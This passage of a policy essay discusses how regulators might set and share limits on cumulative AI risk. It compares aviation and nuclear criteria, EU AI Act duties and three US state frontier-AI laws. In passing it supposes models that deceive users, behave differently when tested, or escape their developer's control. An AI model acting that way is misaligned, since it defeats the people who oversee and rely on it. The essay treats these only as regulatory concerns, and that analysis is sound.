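A regulator with an estimate of the total risk still has to decide whether it is too high. To do this, it needs a risk acceptance criterion, a rule fixed in advance for how much risk is acceptable. Aviation and nuclear regulators have used numerical criteria for decades, and papers on AI often quote two of them. But both limit something narrower than the total harm from an industry, so copying either one would not limit cumulative risk.

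### What the aviation and nuclear figures limit

*System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's current guidance, sets a separate limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for each "catastrophic failure condition", a failure of an aeroplane's systems that would normally destroy the aeroplane and kill several people. The limit rises to about one in ten million for failures that could kill or seriously injure a few people, and to about one in 100,000 for those that might cause lesser injuries.

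The one-in-a-billion figure is a share of a larger limit. Regulators wanted the chance of a serious accident from all such failures together to be at most 1 in 10 million per flight-hour. To check this, someone would have had to analyse every system on the aeroplane together. The regulators instead assumed that an aeroplane has about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions, and allowed each one a hundredth of the total. They acknowledged that the number 100 was arbitrary.

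A limit per flight-hour also lets total risk grow with the amount of flying. Suppose 1,000 aeroplanes of one type each fly 50,000 hours. A failure condition exactly at the limit has about a 5% chance of occurring during the fleet's life, and 100 such conditions would cause five disasters on average. General-purpose models have far more uses than that fleet has flight-hours. At 100 million uses a day, the same limit applied per use would allow about 37 failures a year.

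The FAA doesn't treat its figures as goals for the accident rate, and meeting them is not enough for a design to be approved. The manufacturer must also show that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, and must look for shared causes, such as a maintenance mistake, that could disable several supposedly independent systems at once. For some equipment, including emergency lighting, the FAA could not define the scenarios well enough to calculate a probability, so it relies on specific design features or reliability tests instead, as an AI regulator would probably often need to do.

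The British nuclear figures, which Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung report in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, set limits on individual risk. A member of the public's risk of death is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year (one plant running for one year) and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Such limits don't depend on how many people face the risk. A power station has a limited number of neighbours, but leading AI systems have 700 million weekly users. If each user had a one-in-a-million chance per year of dying because of a chatbot's advice, each person's risk would be on the edge of broadly acceptable, and about 700 people would die every year.

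Many regulators therefore also limit societal risk, the risk that one event kills many people. The Dutch nuclear regulator's limit for an accident that kills 10 people is 1 in 100,000 a year. An accident that kills N times as many people must be N² times as rare, so the limit for 1,000 deaths is 1 in a billion a year. Limits for such events vary widely between regulators. In a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, British regulators accept a 1 in a million annual chance of 1,000 deaths from transporting dangerous substances, while Swiss regulators reject anything above 1 in a billion for fixed installations and tunnels.

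British regulators require companies to reduce risks between the unacceptable and the broadly acceptable levels until they are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). A company must keep adding safeguards until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Suppose a filter on a chatbot would prevent £1 million of harm a year. If it cost £1.5 million a year, it would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but ALARP would probably require it. If it cost £100 million a year, the developer could refuse to add it.

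The cut-off between those two prices is unclear. UKOPA (2025), the association of British pipeline operators, notes that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) insists on gross disproportion without defining "gross". HSE suggests looking at what companies did in comparable circumstances, but there may be few of these for a new technology. Critics also say that ALARP makes companies too cautious and slows innovation. ALARP is also a weak limit on cumulative risk, because fifty developers could each reduce their own risk as far as is reasonably practicable and still leave an unacceptable total.

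### Deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds

Most AI developers use capability thresholds instead. For example, a threshold might require a company to add certain safeguards before releasing a model that can give a novice serious help with making a biological weapon. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, but the agreement let them define these by capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards or the setting in which people use the model. According to Ziosi and colleagues, some companies stop a release when a model reaches a threshold, while others require stronger safeguards at each higher threshold.

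Capabilities are easier to test than risks, but a capability threshold doesn't account for how many criminals there are, what access they have to the model, or how strong everyone's defences are. A company could also unknowingly set its cyber threshold at a much higher level of risk than its biological one.

Koessler and colleagues propose setting a limit on the risk first (a risk threshold) and using it to choose the capability threshold. The ransomware example from the previous section shows how this could work. Without AI, the damage is $10 million a year. Suppose a regulator decides that AI may add at most another $10 million. With AI, there are 360 attacks a year and each successful one costs $1 million, so the highest acceptable success rate is:

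$20 million / (360 × $1 million) = 5.6%

Experts then estimate how much AI systems of different abilities would help attackers. For example, they might estimate that 5.2% of attacks would succeed with help from a system that can solve an easy hacking task, and 6% with help from one that can solve a harder task. The harder task becomes the capability threshold. If a new model can solve it, the developer must add safeguards that bring the expected damage back below $20 million. Testers can check a model against the task without estimating the risk again.

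The right threshold depends on assumptions such as how many attacks criminals make each year. If they make 450, a system that can solve only the easy task already leads to $23.4 million in damage, and the regulator would have to lower the threshold even though no model had changed. Total risk can therefore rise if nobody recalculates the capability threshold.

For now, Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them. If a risk estimate exceeded the threshold, for instance, the developer might have to run more tests, or notify its board or a regulator, who could have a veto.

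Proponents of risk limits give several reasons for setting them. A company that has already spent heavily on a model has an incentive to judge the model's risk acceptable, and a limit set beforehand makes that harder. Limits expressed in a common unit, such as expected deaths, make it easier to spend safety money where it does the most good. A limit on risk also leaves developers free to find better safeguards, whereas a rule that prescribes today's safeguards may soon be outdated.

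The main objection is that risk estimates are unreliable, which is why Koessler and colleagues would still rely mainly on capability thresholds. A fixed limit also gives companies a reason to underestimate the risk. Because estimates can differ by more than a factor of ten, a company could nearly always find one below the limit. Koessler and colleagues suggest using outside assessors, or asking different people to estimate different steps of an attack so that no one controls the final figure. Relying mainly on capability thresholds also helps, because experts choose them before anyone knows how the next model will score.

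Another objection is that developers of general-purpose models, like electricity providers, can't foresee every use and shouldn't have to answer for all of them. Koessler and colleagues reply that regulators can specify which effects count. They think limits on developers may be especially justified for single events that cause large-scale harm when there is no downstream developer to hold responsible. That is a sensible start, but it leaves out harms that build up from many small errors.

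*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, from the University of California, Berkeley, covers more of these harms. Its first draft dealt only with dangerous capabilities that people could misuse. After workshop feedback, the researchers added harms such as large-scale discrimination and economic disruption. They came to think that the most likely "insidious" risks would be the cumulative effects of AI systems in critical areas of life.

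The Berkeley researchers recommend comparing each model with a suitable base case to distinguish minimal from substantial increases in risk, and testing how capabilities and models interact. They also want developers to supplement numerical estimates with qualitative ones and include a margin of safety. If an estimate could be ten times too low, a limit of 1 in 10,000 would require an estimate below 1 in 100,000. The EU's code of practice requires such a margin, but Ziosi and colleagues find that developers often leave it out. The Berkeley researchers prefer "good, not perfect" thresholds now to better ones later, but they don't draw explicit red lines or say exactly how unlikely each harm must be, so a regulator would still have to choose the numbers.

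### Judging unlike harms together

Risks are fairly easy to combine when they are measured in the same unit. US rules for rocket launches used to set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers: explosive debris, toxic gas and blast. They now set one limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, about the same total as before. A launch with a risk of 80 in a million from debris and almost none from the other two would have failed the old rules but passes the new one. This is reasonable if the regulator cares about how many people get hurt, not what hurts them.

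Fraud, discrimination and leaks of medical records have no common unit. A regulator could combine them in a weighted sum by scoring each harm, multiplying each score by a weight for the harm's importance and adding the results. Suppose model A scores 6 for fraud and 2 for discrimination, while model B scores 2 for fraud and 4 for discrimination. With equal weights, A totals 8 and B totals 6, so B looks safer. If discrimination counts three times as much as fraud, A totals 12 and B totals 14, so A looks safer. The ranking depends on the weights, and testing the models cannot show which weights are right.

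A regulator could also let a developer increase one risk if it has reduced another by at least as much, which risk managers call "globally at least equivalent." This works best when the same people face both risks. It is harder to defend when, for example, a bank's customers lose less to fraud because the bank's new model wrongly closes more immigrants' accounts.

A veto avoids such trade-offs because a model fails if any single risk is unacceptable. This protects rights better than a weighted sum does, but it doesn't limit accumulated risk. A model at 90% of the limit for each of ten harms would pass, while one at 110% of a single limit and almost zero on the others would fail. Ziosi and colleagues find little research on whether any of the traditional methods work for general-purpose models.

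Regulators of toxic chemicals have a way to detect several acceptable exposures that add up to an unacceptable one. They divide a person's exposure to each chemical by a reference level, which is an exposure they consider safe on its own, and add up the ratios. The total is called the hazard index:

HI = E₁/R₁ + E₂/R₂ + … + Eₙ/Rₙ

Here E is the exposure to each chemical and R is its reference level. Suppose three solvents in a workshop have ratios of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3. Each is below 1, so each passes its own check, but the index is 1.2. The combined exposure is therefore above the level the regulator treats as safe and needs a closer look. The index isn't a probability of illness, and a value above 1 doesn't mean that anyone will fall ill.

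The sum makes sense only if the chemicals have a common effect, as when all three solvents damage the liver. If the third damages only the lungs, the regulator should calculate 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9 for the liver and 0.3 for the lungs, and both pass. The index can also understate the risk if one chemical makes another more toxic.

Different AI harms rarely have a common effect. If a model is at 0.4 of its limit for fraud, 0.5 for discrimination and 0.3 for privacy, the total of 1.2 doesn't measure any actual harm. The three limits may also have different safety margins, so 0.5 on one may be more worrying than 0.5 on another. And the harms can make each other worse, as when leaked personal data helps criminals write more convincing scam emails.

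The index would be more useful for adding up one kind of harm across several models. Suppose a regulator limits the total increase in phishing losses, and three models would each add 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3 of that limit. The sum is 1.2, which suggests the models would together exceed the limit, although the true total may be lower if they help the same criminals. But developers would have to report how close each model is to the limit, because pass-or-fail results on a capability threshold can't be added up.

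A regulator could combine these methods by keeping a veto for breaches of rights, adding up harms that have a common unit, and requiring a written explanation for the remaining trade-offs. The EU's code of practice includes a test of overall systemic risk, but any such test depends on someone's judgement of how much each kind of harm matters.

### Sharing one limit

Even with a single kind of harm, a total limit is of little use to a developer that doesn't know its own share. Suppose a country decides that the chance of an AI-assisted attack that kills at least 1,000 people should be no more than 1 in 10,000 a year from all general-purpose models combined. There are ten developers, each with five models. An equal split gives each model:

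(1/10,000) / (10 × 5) = 1/500,000 per year

If every model stays within its share, the chance of at least one such attack through a single model can't exceed 1 in 10,000, whether or not the models' failures are independent. But nobody could confirm from experience that a model was within its share. By the rule of three, that would take 1.5 million model-years without an attack, or 30,000 years for fifty models. The regulator would have to rely on risk models, and if all of them left out the same ability and gave estimates five times too low, the true total would be 1 in 2,000.

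An equal split among models is also unfair to some developers, since a model with 100 million users gets the same allowance as one with 5 million. A developer could double its allowance by releasing ten slightly different models instead of five. Giving each developer an equal share would prevent this, but a company with one small research model would then get as much as the market leader. Shares proportional to use would be fairer to large developers but would let the biggest companies keep most of the allowance.

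Dividing a risk limit among models can allow too much risk if the models share a flaw. Suppose all fifty models have the same flaw, and it has a 1 in 500,000 chance per year of letting attackers use all of them at once. The chance of any attack is then far below the total limit of 1 in 10,000, but a single attack could kill fifty times as many people. Under the Dutch rule, such an attack would have to be 2,500 times as rare as an attack using one model, or 1 in 25 million a year. It would therefore be fifty times too likely, even though every model is within its share of the limit.

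Some attacks might also require a combination of two models. Their risk wouldn't fall within either model's share, so the regulator could reserve part of the limit for them. Reserving a fifth would leave each model with 1 in 625,000. The size of the reserve would be a guess, as the 100 failure conditions were in aviation, but a regulator that reserves nothing is assuming that these attacks can't happen.

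**New entrants** would push the total risk above a limit that the regulator has already shared out in full. If an eleventh company releases five models, each with the same allowance as existing models, the total becomes 1.1 in 10,000. The regulator could reduce every model's share to 1 in 550,000, but some existing models that met the old limit would then breach the new one. It could refuse the newcomer, which would protect the existing companies from competition. Or it could reserve some allowance for future entrants, and make the first ten companies meet a stricter limit until those entrants arrive.

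Radiation protection offers a partial precedent. British guidance advises that a single new source should give a member of the public less than 0.3 millisieverts of radiation a year, while the limit for a person off the site is 1 millisievert. Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, considers that a site under one operator must meet both. Three sources just under 0.3 would leave about 0.1 for everything else, so a fourth of the same size would fit only if others gave off less. This works because one operator can add up the doses for the whole site. For AI, the regulator would have to add up the risks itself, using reports from competing companies.

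**Open-weight models** are the hardest to fit into a shared limit. When a company withdraws a model from its own servers, the regulator can give that model's allowance to another, but an open-weight model keeps its allowance as long as people can usefully run copies of it. If developers released ten such models a year, each with a 1 in 500,000 share, they would use up the limit in five years. An open-weight model's risk may also rise after release as people modify their copies, or fall if everyone moves to newer models or defences improve.

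Many of these models will come from developers abroad, whom the regulator can't control. It would have to subtract their estimated risk from the limit and divide the rest among domestic models. If foreign models used up 60% of the limit, the regulator would have 40% left to divide among fifty domestic models, or 1 in 1.25 million each. If foreign models used up more than 100%, the regulator would have to choose between stopping all domestic developers, raising the limit and paying for better defences, even though each domestic developer could correctly say that its own marginal risk was small.

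### Who should set the limit?

Each AI developer mostly chooses its own thresholds. Developers know their models best, but they profit from releasing them while other people suffer much of the harm. Koessler and colleagues conclude that regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives to set limits. Regulators may also have intelligence about criminals and terrorists that companies lack. Cumulative risk is another reason for regulators to set limits, because a developer can't work out its fair share of the total without knowing what all the others are doing.

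However, a regulator's staff are not elected, and deciding how many deaths are acceptable is hardly a technical question. For nuclear power, Britain split this work among Parliament, a public inquiry and the regulator, HSE. Parliament passed the Health and Safety at Work Act in 1974, and ALARP grew out of it. In 1986, a public inquiry into a new power station, Sizewell B, recommended that HSE publish guidelines on how much risk to workers and the public was tolerable, and HSE (1988) did so.

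Fourteen years is too long to wait for AI limits, but a similar division of labour could work faster. A legislature could settle the questions whose answers change slowly, such as which harms no benefit can justify and how cautious to be when estimates are poor. The regulator could set the numerical limits and revise each developer's share as models are released and retired. Developers could propose the capability thresholds, since they know what their models can do, and the regulator could check whether those thresholds keep the risk within the limit.

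Public panels would be most useful for weighing unlike harms, because experts have no special authority on whether a privacy breach is worse than a financial loss. Ziosi and colleagues cite proposals for such panels. Few people have a considered opinion on whether a risk of 1 in 10,000 is too high, so a panel would probably do better with concrete choices, such as whether to accept 200 more wrongful account closures to prevent £1 million of fraud. Its answers would still depend on who took part and how the organisers worded the questions. Voters can't remove a panel, so a legislature or regulator should have to publicly adopt and defend the weights it gives to different harms.

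## Should rules attach to the model, the developer or the use?

In an invented example, ten developers each run eight models, and each model has an independent 0.09% chance of causing a disaster this year. A regulator who examines models one at a time will find a risk of 0.09%, and one who examines all of a developer's models together will find about 0.7%. If a tenth of such disasters happen in hospitals, a hospital regulator who looks at every model will also find about 0.7%. None of the three will find the overall risk, which is a chance of about 7% that at least one disaster happens across all 80 models.

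A legislature that wants to limit cumulative risk has to choose whether to attach legal duties to powerful models, to the companies that build them, or to particular uses such as hiring. Most of the debate has been about which choice catches serious dangers without slowing innovation. The legislature should also consider how much of the total risk each kind of rule would let a regulator see.

### Rules on the model

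The case for regulating models is that a hazard is easiest to catch before it spreads. If 1,000 firms build products on a model with a hidden flaw, one good test before release can protect all their customers. The firms would probably not find the flaw themselves, because they see only the model's answers to their own requests. Individual users are even less likely to find it, especially if the flaw is a tendency to deceive them. If the developer publishes the model's weights, the test before release may be the last chance to act.

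Model-based rules suit correlated failures, and they can also cover repeated use if the assessor accounts for the number of uses. They don't cover harm that several developers' models cause together, or harm that originates outside a model.

A model-based law also has to specify which models it covers. Legislators have mostly used training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that no research shows models above this threshold to be especially dangerous. The bill's supporters mostly agreed, and defended the threshold as a rough way to cover the next generation of models.

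It might not have caught them. In the same month as the veto, OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers and does better with more computing power for that reasoning. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at mathematics and coding, although its training almost certainly used less compute than the threshold. Distillation can also produce capable models below the threshold, and hundreds of small models can be run together as one capable system.

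Even counting the operations is difficult. Ball and Ramakrishnan list several questions that a legislator would have to answer:

- Should the count include the computing power a developer used to generate artificial training data?
- If a training run fails and restarts from an earlier point, do the lost operations count?
- If a model keeps learning while people use it, when does its training end?
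- If a covered model designs a more efficient successor, does the law cover the successor too?

The three state laws discussed below answer some of these questions. They count any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward) along with the original run. A model that uses 9 × 10^25 operations in its first training run and 2 × 10^25 afterwards therefore totals 1.1 × 10^26, which exceeds the threshold. But the definitions don't settle whether failed runs or artificial data count, and two states could reach different answers.

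A legislature could instead cover any model that shows a dangerous ability. Developers would then have a reason not to look for such abilities, because finding one would bring them under the law. An advantage of a compute threshold is that developers can work out before training whether the law will apply.

These objections mainly apply to using a property of the model to decide whom the law covers. They are much weaker against testing models, since a law that covered a company for some other reason could still require it to test all its models, including the small ones.

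### Rules on the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose a law that applies to companies instead. Their sample wording would cover any developer that spent more than an illustrative $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development last year, or plans to this year. They estimate that five to ten American firms are building the most advanced systems, so a regulator with few technical staff could concentrate on those.

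Regulators approve each drug individually because a drug rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory. In banking, they supervise the whole bank, since one of its products can become risky overnight when something goes wrong elsewhere in the bank. AI models seem closer to bank products than to drugs because developers keep changing them, connecting them to new tools and defending them against new attacks.

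Company-based rules can cover several risks that model-based rules miss. A foreign government might steal a valuable training method and use it to build its own models. An employee might sabotage the company's safety systems. A developer might use an unreleased model to trade on financial markets, and the danger would depend partly on the staff and software around the model. Two models in one company can also be more dangerous together than apart. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a company that has both a highly capable agent with no knowledge of biological weapons and a weaker model with that knowledge.

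A company-based law also avoids having to define what counts as a new model. If a report is due only when a developer releases a new model, someone must decide whether each update qualifies. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest regular reports on everything the company is training, storing or deploying, with extra notice of major decisions in between. This is probably the best part of the proposal for cumulative risk. Twenty updates that each seem too small to report would all appear in the next regular report, and the regulator could compare the company's models with those of a year earlier.

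One objection is that a company could split its spending among several subsidiaries to stay below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply, rightly, it seems, that courts and regulators already treat linked companies as one in banking and labour law, and that such tricks would be obvious in an industry with so few leading firms.

They admit that they have no very good answer to the objection that dangerous abilities could spread to smaller developers, and suggest making critical infrastructure more resilient. The problem is worse for cumulative risk than for the catastrophes they have in mind. If five large companies' models cause £60 million of fraud a year between them, and forty small companies' models cause £1 million each, a law that covers only the large companies leaves out 40% of the losses.

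Open weights create another gap. A developer may go bankrupt or cut its spending below $1 billion while thousands of people continue to run its models. Under a law that applies only to large developers, regulators would then have nobody to supervise, though the risk would be the same as before.

The banking comparison also shows a limit of this approach. Before the 2008 financial crisis, regulators mostly supervised banks one at a time, but many banks held similar mortgage investments and got into trouble together. Regulators have since added bodies that watch the whole financial system, and stress tests in which large banks must calculate their losses from the same hypothetical recession. An AI regulator could ask every large developer what would happen if one new attack worked on all their models. Supervising companies would give the regulator the access to do this, but somebody would still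 have to combine the answers.

### Rules on the use

People who prefer use-based rules argue that nobody can judge an AI system's answer without knowing what someone will do with it. A bank knows which customers its software turns down, and a hospital knows which patients are too ill to wait. Banks and hospitals already have regulators, and fraud is illegal with or without AI. Use-based rules also apply equally to products built on large and small models, and can deal with discrimination and invasions of privacy, which have little to do with training compute.

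A regulator for one sector can also track harm across developers. If it collects reports of wrong insulin doses from every hospital's software, it may find a pattern even though the products run on five companies' models. Checking each model or company separately would not reveal the total number of wrong doses.

However, use-based laws often put the duty on each user separately. Texas legislators considered such a bill, HB 1709, until March 2025. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, it would have required developers, distributors and corporate users to write risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that materially affect people's access to jobs, loans, insurance and other services. The bill defined a "decision" so broadly that an employer might have needed an assessment just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. (Their example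 is a small business, although by their own account the bill exempted corporate users that qualify as small. A larger employer would still have had the problem.)

Suppose 10,000 employers use hiring software built on one model, and the model wrongly rejects one older applicant a year at each employer, or 10,000 people a year in total. If each employer spends $5,000 on an assessment, together they spend $50 million, but none of them would notice a problem from one unexplained rejection. A regulator would see the pattern only if it collected the results in a common format and added them up.

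Use-based rules are also poorly suited to dangers that arise in training. A company that buys access to a model can't tell whether the model behaves differently when its input looks like a test. And legislators would have to list the dangerous uses in advance, which is hard when people keep finding new uses for the technology. Ball and Ramakrishnan also worry that paperwork would discourage firms from experimenting with AI, when most of the economic benefit of a general technology comes from wide adoption.

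They don't think company-based rules should replace rules on models or uses, and a mixture is clearly better for cumulative risk. Testing models reveals shared faults, supervising companies covers internal work and gradual change, and sector regulators see harms that depend on the setting. Existing laws already mix the three, though none of the laws below combines the findings from each.

### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

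The EU uses a compute threshold, but only as a presumption. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the AI Act's transparency and copyright duties apply to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^23 operations. Above 10^25, the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and its developer must also keep it safe and secure. According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), this second threshold captured every leading model at the time of publication. It is a tenth of the American threshold, so the developer of a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would have systemic-risk duties in Europe but no duties under the three state laws.

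A developer can try to show that its model poses no systemic risk despite being above the compute threshold. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The criteria in the Act's Annex XIII include reach, and the Commission presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once it has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Designation partly answers the objection about o1-mini and makes the number of users relevant to whether the law applies, which a compute threshold alone can't do.

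Under the EU AI Act, developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act's definition of systemic risk covers serious effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole that can spread through the supply chain. The definition doesn't require a single event, so gradual harms could qualify if they stem from the abilities of the most capable models.

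CSET notes that the Act is vague about how to meet these duties. The code of practice fills in the details. Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that it does.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) also partly addresses the complaint that model-based rules ignore everything around the model. Under the code, the assessment should take into account the system the model will be part of, the other software connected to it and the computing power available when people use it. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin adds that developers must consider wider trends, such as more efficient training methods and forecasts of computing power.

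Signatories must set their risk acceptance criteria in advance, then judge whether each systemic risk and the overall systemic risk are acceptable. They must use this judgement to decide whether to go ahead with developing, selling or using the model, according to the text in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website's *AI Act Documents*. A developer therefore can't approve a model merely because each risk is acceptable on its own.

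This is more than the American laws require, but it has two gaps. Developers write their own criteria, so two companies could reach opposite decisions about equally risky models. And "overall" refers to the risks from one model, so a company with eight models judges each one separately, and nobody has to judge the combined risk of all eight. Trends in the rest of the market help a developer estimate its own model's risk, but the developer doesn't have to estimate the risk from the market as a whole.

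The code requires less of developers whose models are "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the full process. Such a developer does not need independent external evaluators. It may also be exempt from publishing summaries of its safety framework and model report, according to the same site's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

This resembles the competitor clauses in developers' own safety frameworks, but it is considerably safer. The comparison must be with a model whose risks somebody has fully assessed and found acceptable, so a developer can't use a careless rival's model to justify its own risks. The developer must also know the other model well, which usually means that it built both. Because every comparison goes back to a fully assessed model, small increases in risk can't easily build up from one release to the next.

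Like the GAMAB rule in transport, though, the shortcut doesn't account for the number of models. Suppose a fully assessed model makes ten serious errors a day. If its developer releases nine similar models, each with as many users, and the first keeps its own, the total rises to 100 a day. All nine could skip the outside evaluation because each is as safe as the original.

Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It is too early to judge how strictly the Commission will apply the requirement about overall risk. The Commission could use its powers to collect and combine figures from every large developer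 in the European market, but the Act doesn't require this.

### Three American state laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed very similar laws on the most advanced models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the laws together amount to a national standard in practice, because developers offer their models in these states as well as everywhere else.

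California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A "large" frontier developer must also have had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting its affiliates. The law therefore uses a model's training compute to determine which developers it covers, but many of its duties concern how the company behaves. Ball and Ramakrishnan think mixtures like this could be a sensible step towards purely company-based rules.

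A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe:

- how the company decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and what safeguards it applies
- how it uses outside assessors
- how it protects unreleased weights from theft
- how it manages the risk from its own use of its models.

The company must publish a summary of its risk assessment when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Smaller frontier developers don't need a framework, but they must publish basic information about each model and report serious incidents.

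None of this limits how much risk a company may take, because the company chooses its own thresholds. The state can penalise it for breaking them or for making misleading statements about the risk, but a company with a lax framework could comply fully.

New York's RAISE Act has the same basic structure as California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes their requirements for frameworks and transparency reports as identical. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an April 2026 legal alert, reports that the governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026 and that the act gives a new office in the Department of Financial Services power to make rules. California's law has no regulator dedicated to AI.

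Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, requires independent audits. Neither of the other two laws does, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) shows that an earlier version of California's bill required annual audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

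| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but frameworks and audits a year later |
| Serious incidents: deadline for reporting | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
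| Independent audit | None required | None required | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| State's first public summary of incidents | From January 2027 | From January 2028 | By January 2029 |

All three laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The penalties are small for the companies involved. A developer with $50 billion in revenue would pay at most $1 million for a first violation, or 0.002% of its revenue, whereas the EU could fine it $1.5 billion. Bad publicity might cost the developer more than the American fine.

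The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to have no financial interest in the developer and to see the unredacted versions of its published documents. The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and how well its internal controls work. That makes it harder for a developer to ignore its own framework. But the auditor doesn't have to decide whether the developer's thresholds are strict enough or assess the combined risk of its models.

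#### What counts as a catastrophe

The three laws share a definition of catastrophic risk that covers only harm "arising from a single incident", and this restriction is the most important part of the laws for cumulative risk. The incident must be one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. It must also involve expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out with no meaningful human oversight; or a model that escapes the control of its developer or user.

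Suppose AI agents commit a million separate frauds, each costing a different person $2,000. The losses total $2 billion, but no single incident comes near the threshold. One cyberattack that destroyed $1.1 billion of property would exceed it. None of the laws defines "single incident", so a prosecutor might argue that one agent's automated fraud campaign is a single incident however many victims it has. That argument would be unlikely to work if the frauds came from thousands of unrelated criminals using five companies' models.

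The definition therefore leaves out most of the ways small harms build up. It doesn't cover a chatbot that slowly leaves many vulnerable users worse off, hiring software that rejects a few people at each employer, or the gradual weakening of institutions in Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis. The legislators wanted to concentrate on extreme dangers from the most advanced models and avoid burdening smaller companies, so they left other harms to other laws. Those laws still apply, but none of the three state laws connects its own rules to them.

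The same definition is stricter than the developers' own frameworks in two other respects. First, it covers a model that would "materially contribute" to a catastrophe, even if the catastrophe could have happened without it. If a terrorist uses two companies' models, both may have contributed. Meta's framework, read literally, would exclude a model if the catastrophe could have happened without it.

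Second, the definition excludes information from a model if people can already get it in much the same form from a source "other than a foundation model". This is effectively a pre-AI baseline. A developer can show that its model reveals nothing new by pointing to a textbook or a search engine, but not to a competitor's chatbot. The laws therefore avoid risk creep for this kind of information, although legislators may not have chosen the wording for that reason.

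#### How much of a company, and of the market?

The laws come close to requiring a company-wide assessment only for risk from internal use. The summaries that developers send to the states cover risk from internal use of their "frontier models", in the plural. But a company could comply by summarising a separate assessment of each model, and the assessments it publishes at release each cover one model. The agent and the weaker model with knowledge of biological weapons could each pass without anyone examining them together.

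Only the state agencies will see reports from all the large developers. Each agency must publish an annual summary of the serious incidents it has reviewed, without naming the companies. These summaries could reveal a trend across the market, but only after people have been hurt or a model has been caught deceiving its developer. They will also leave out frequent small harms, because those don't count as serious incidents.

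New York and Illinois give their agencies some room to do more. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires the annual report to also include any information the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. The office could therefore publish an estimate of the total risk from all developers without a new law. It would have to leave out trade secrets and would probably need figures on how many people use each model, which the law doesn't require companies to supply. California's agency has the narrower task of reporting on incidents.

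All three laws leave out developers below 10^26 operations. California's legislators wrote in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that further legislation may then be necessary. The state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year from 2027 and could recommend a lower threshold. A lower threshold would cover more developers, but it would not make anyone responsible for adding up their risks.

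### The White House accord, Britain and China

The White House accord of September 2026 is a voluntary agreement between the US government and leading AI companies. It applies to companies rather than to particular models or uses, so its structure is close to what Ball and Ramakrishnan propose. But breaking a promise under the accord isn't illegal, so a regulator couldn't use the accord to enforce a limit on total risk. For cumulative risk, it would mainly be useful for getting competitors to share information they would otherwise keep to themselves.

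Britain has no law like the EU's or the three states'. Since a government white paper in 2023, it has mostly relied on existing regulators to apply general principles to AI in their own fields. This is use-based regulation, which has the advantage that a medical or financial regulator can look at products from many developers. But no regulator has a duty to combine what the others find, and harms that fall outside every regulator's field may go uncounted.

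China's main rules on generative AI apply to services that companies offer to the public. Under interim measures from 2023, a provider whose service could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. The measures cover services built on models of any size, including small ones that a high compute threshold would miss. They don't apply to models that a company develops but doesn't offer to the public in China, so they reach little of the internal use that the American laws cover. The register could give the authorities a list of services across the market, but it wouldn't show the combined risk of those services.

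### Who must assess what?

This table shows the widest assessment each regime requires. Access to several companies' reports counts as assessing the market only if somebody must also estimate the combined risk.

| Regime | One model | One firm's whole set of models | The whole market |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Yes. Signatories of the code must also judge the model's overall systemic risk | No | No |
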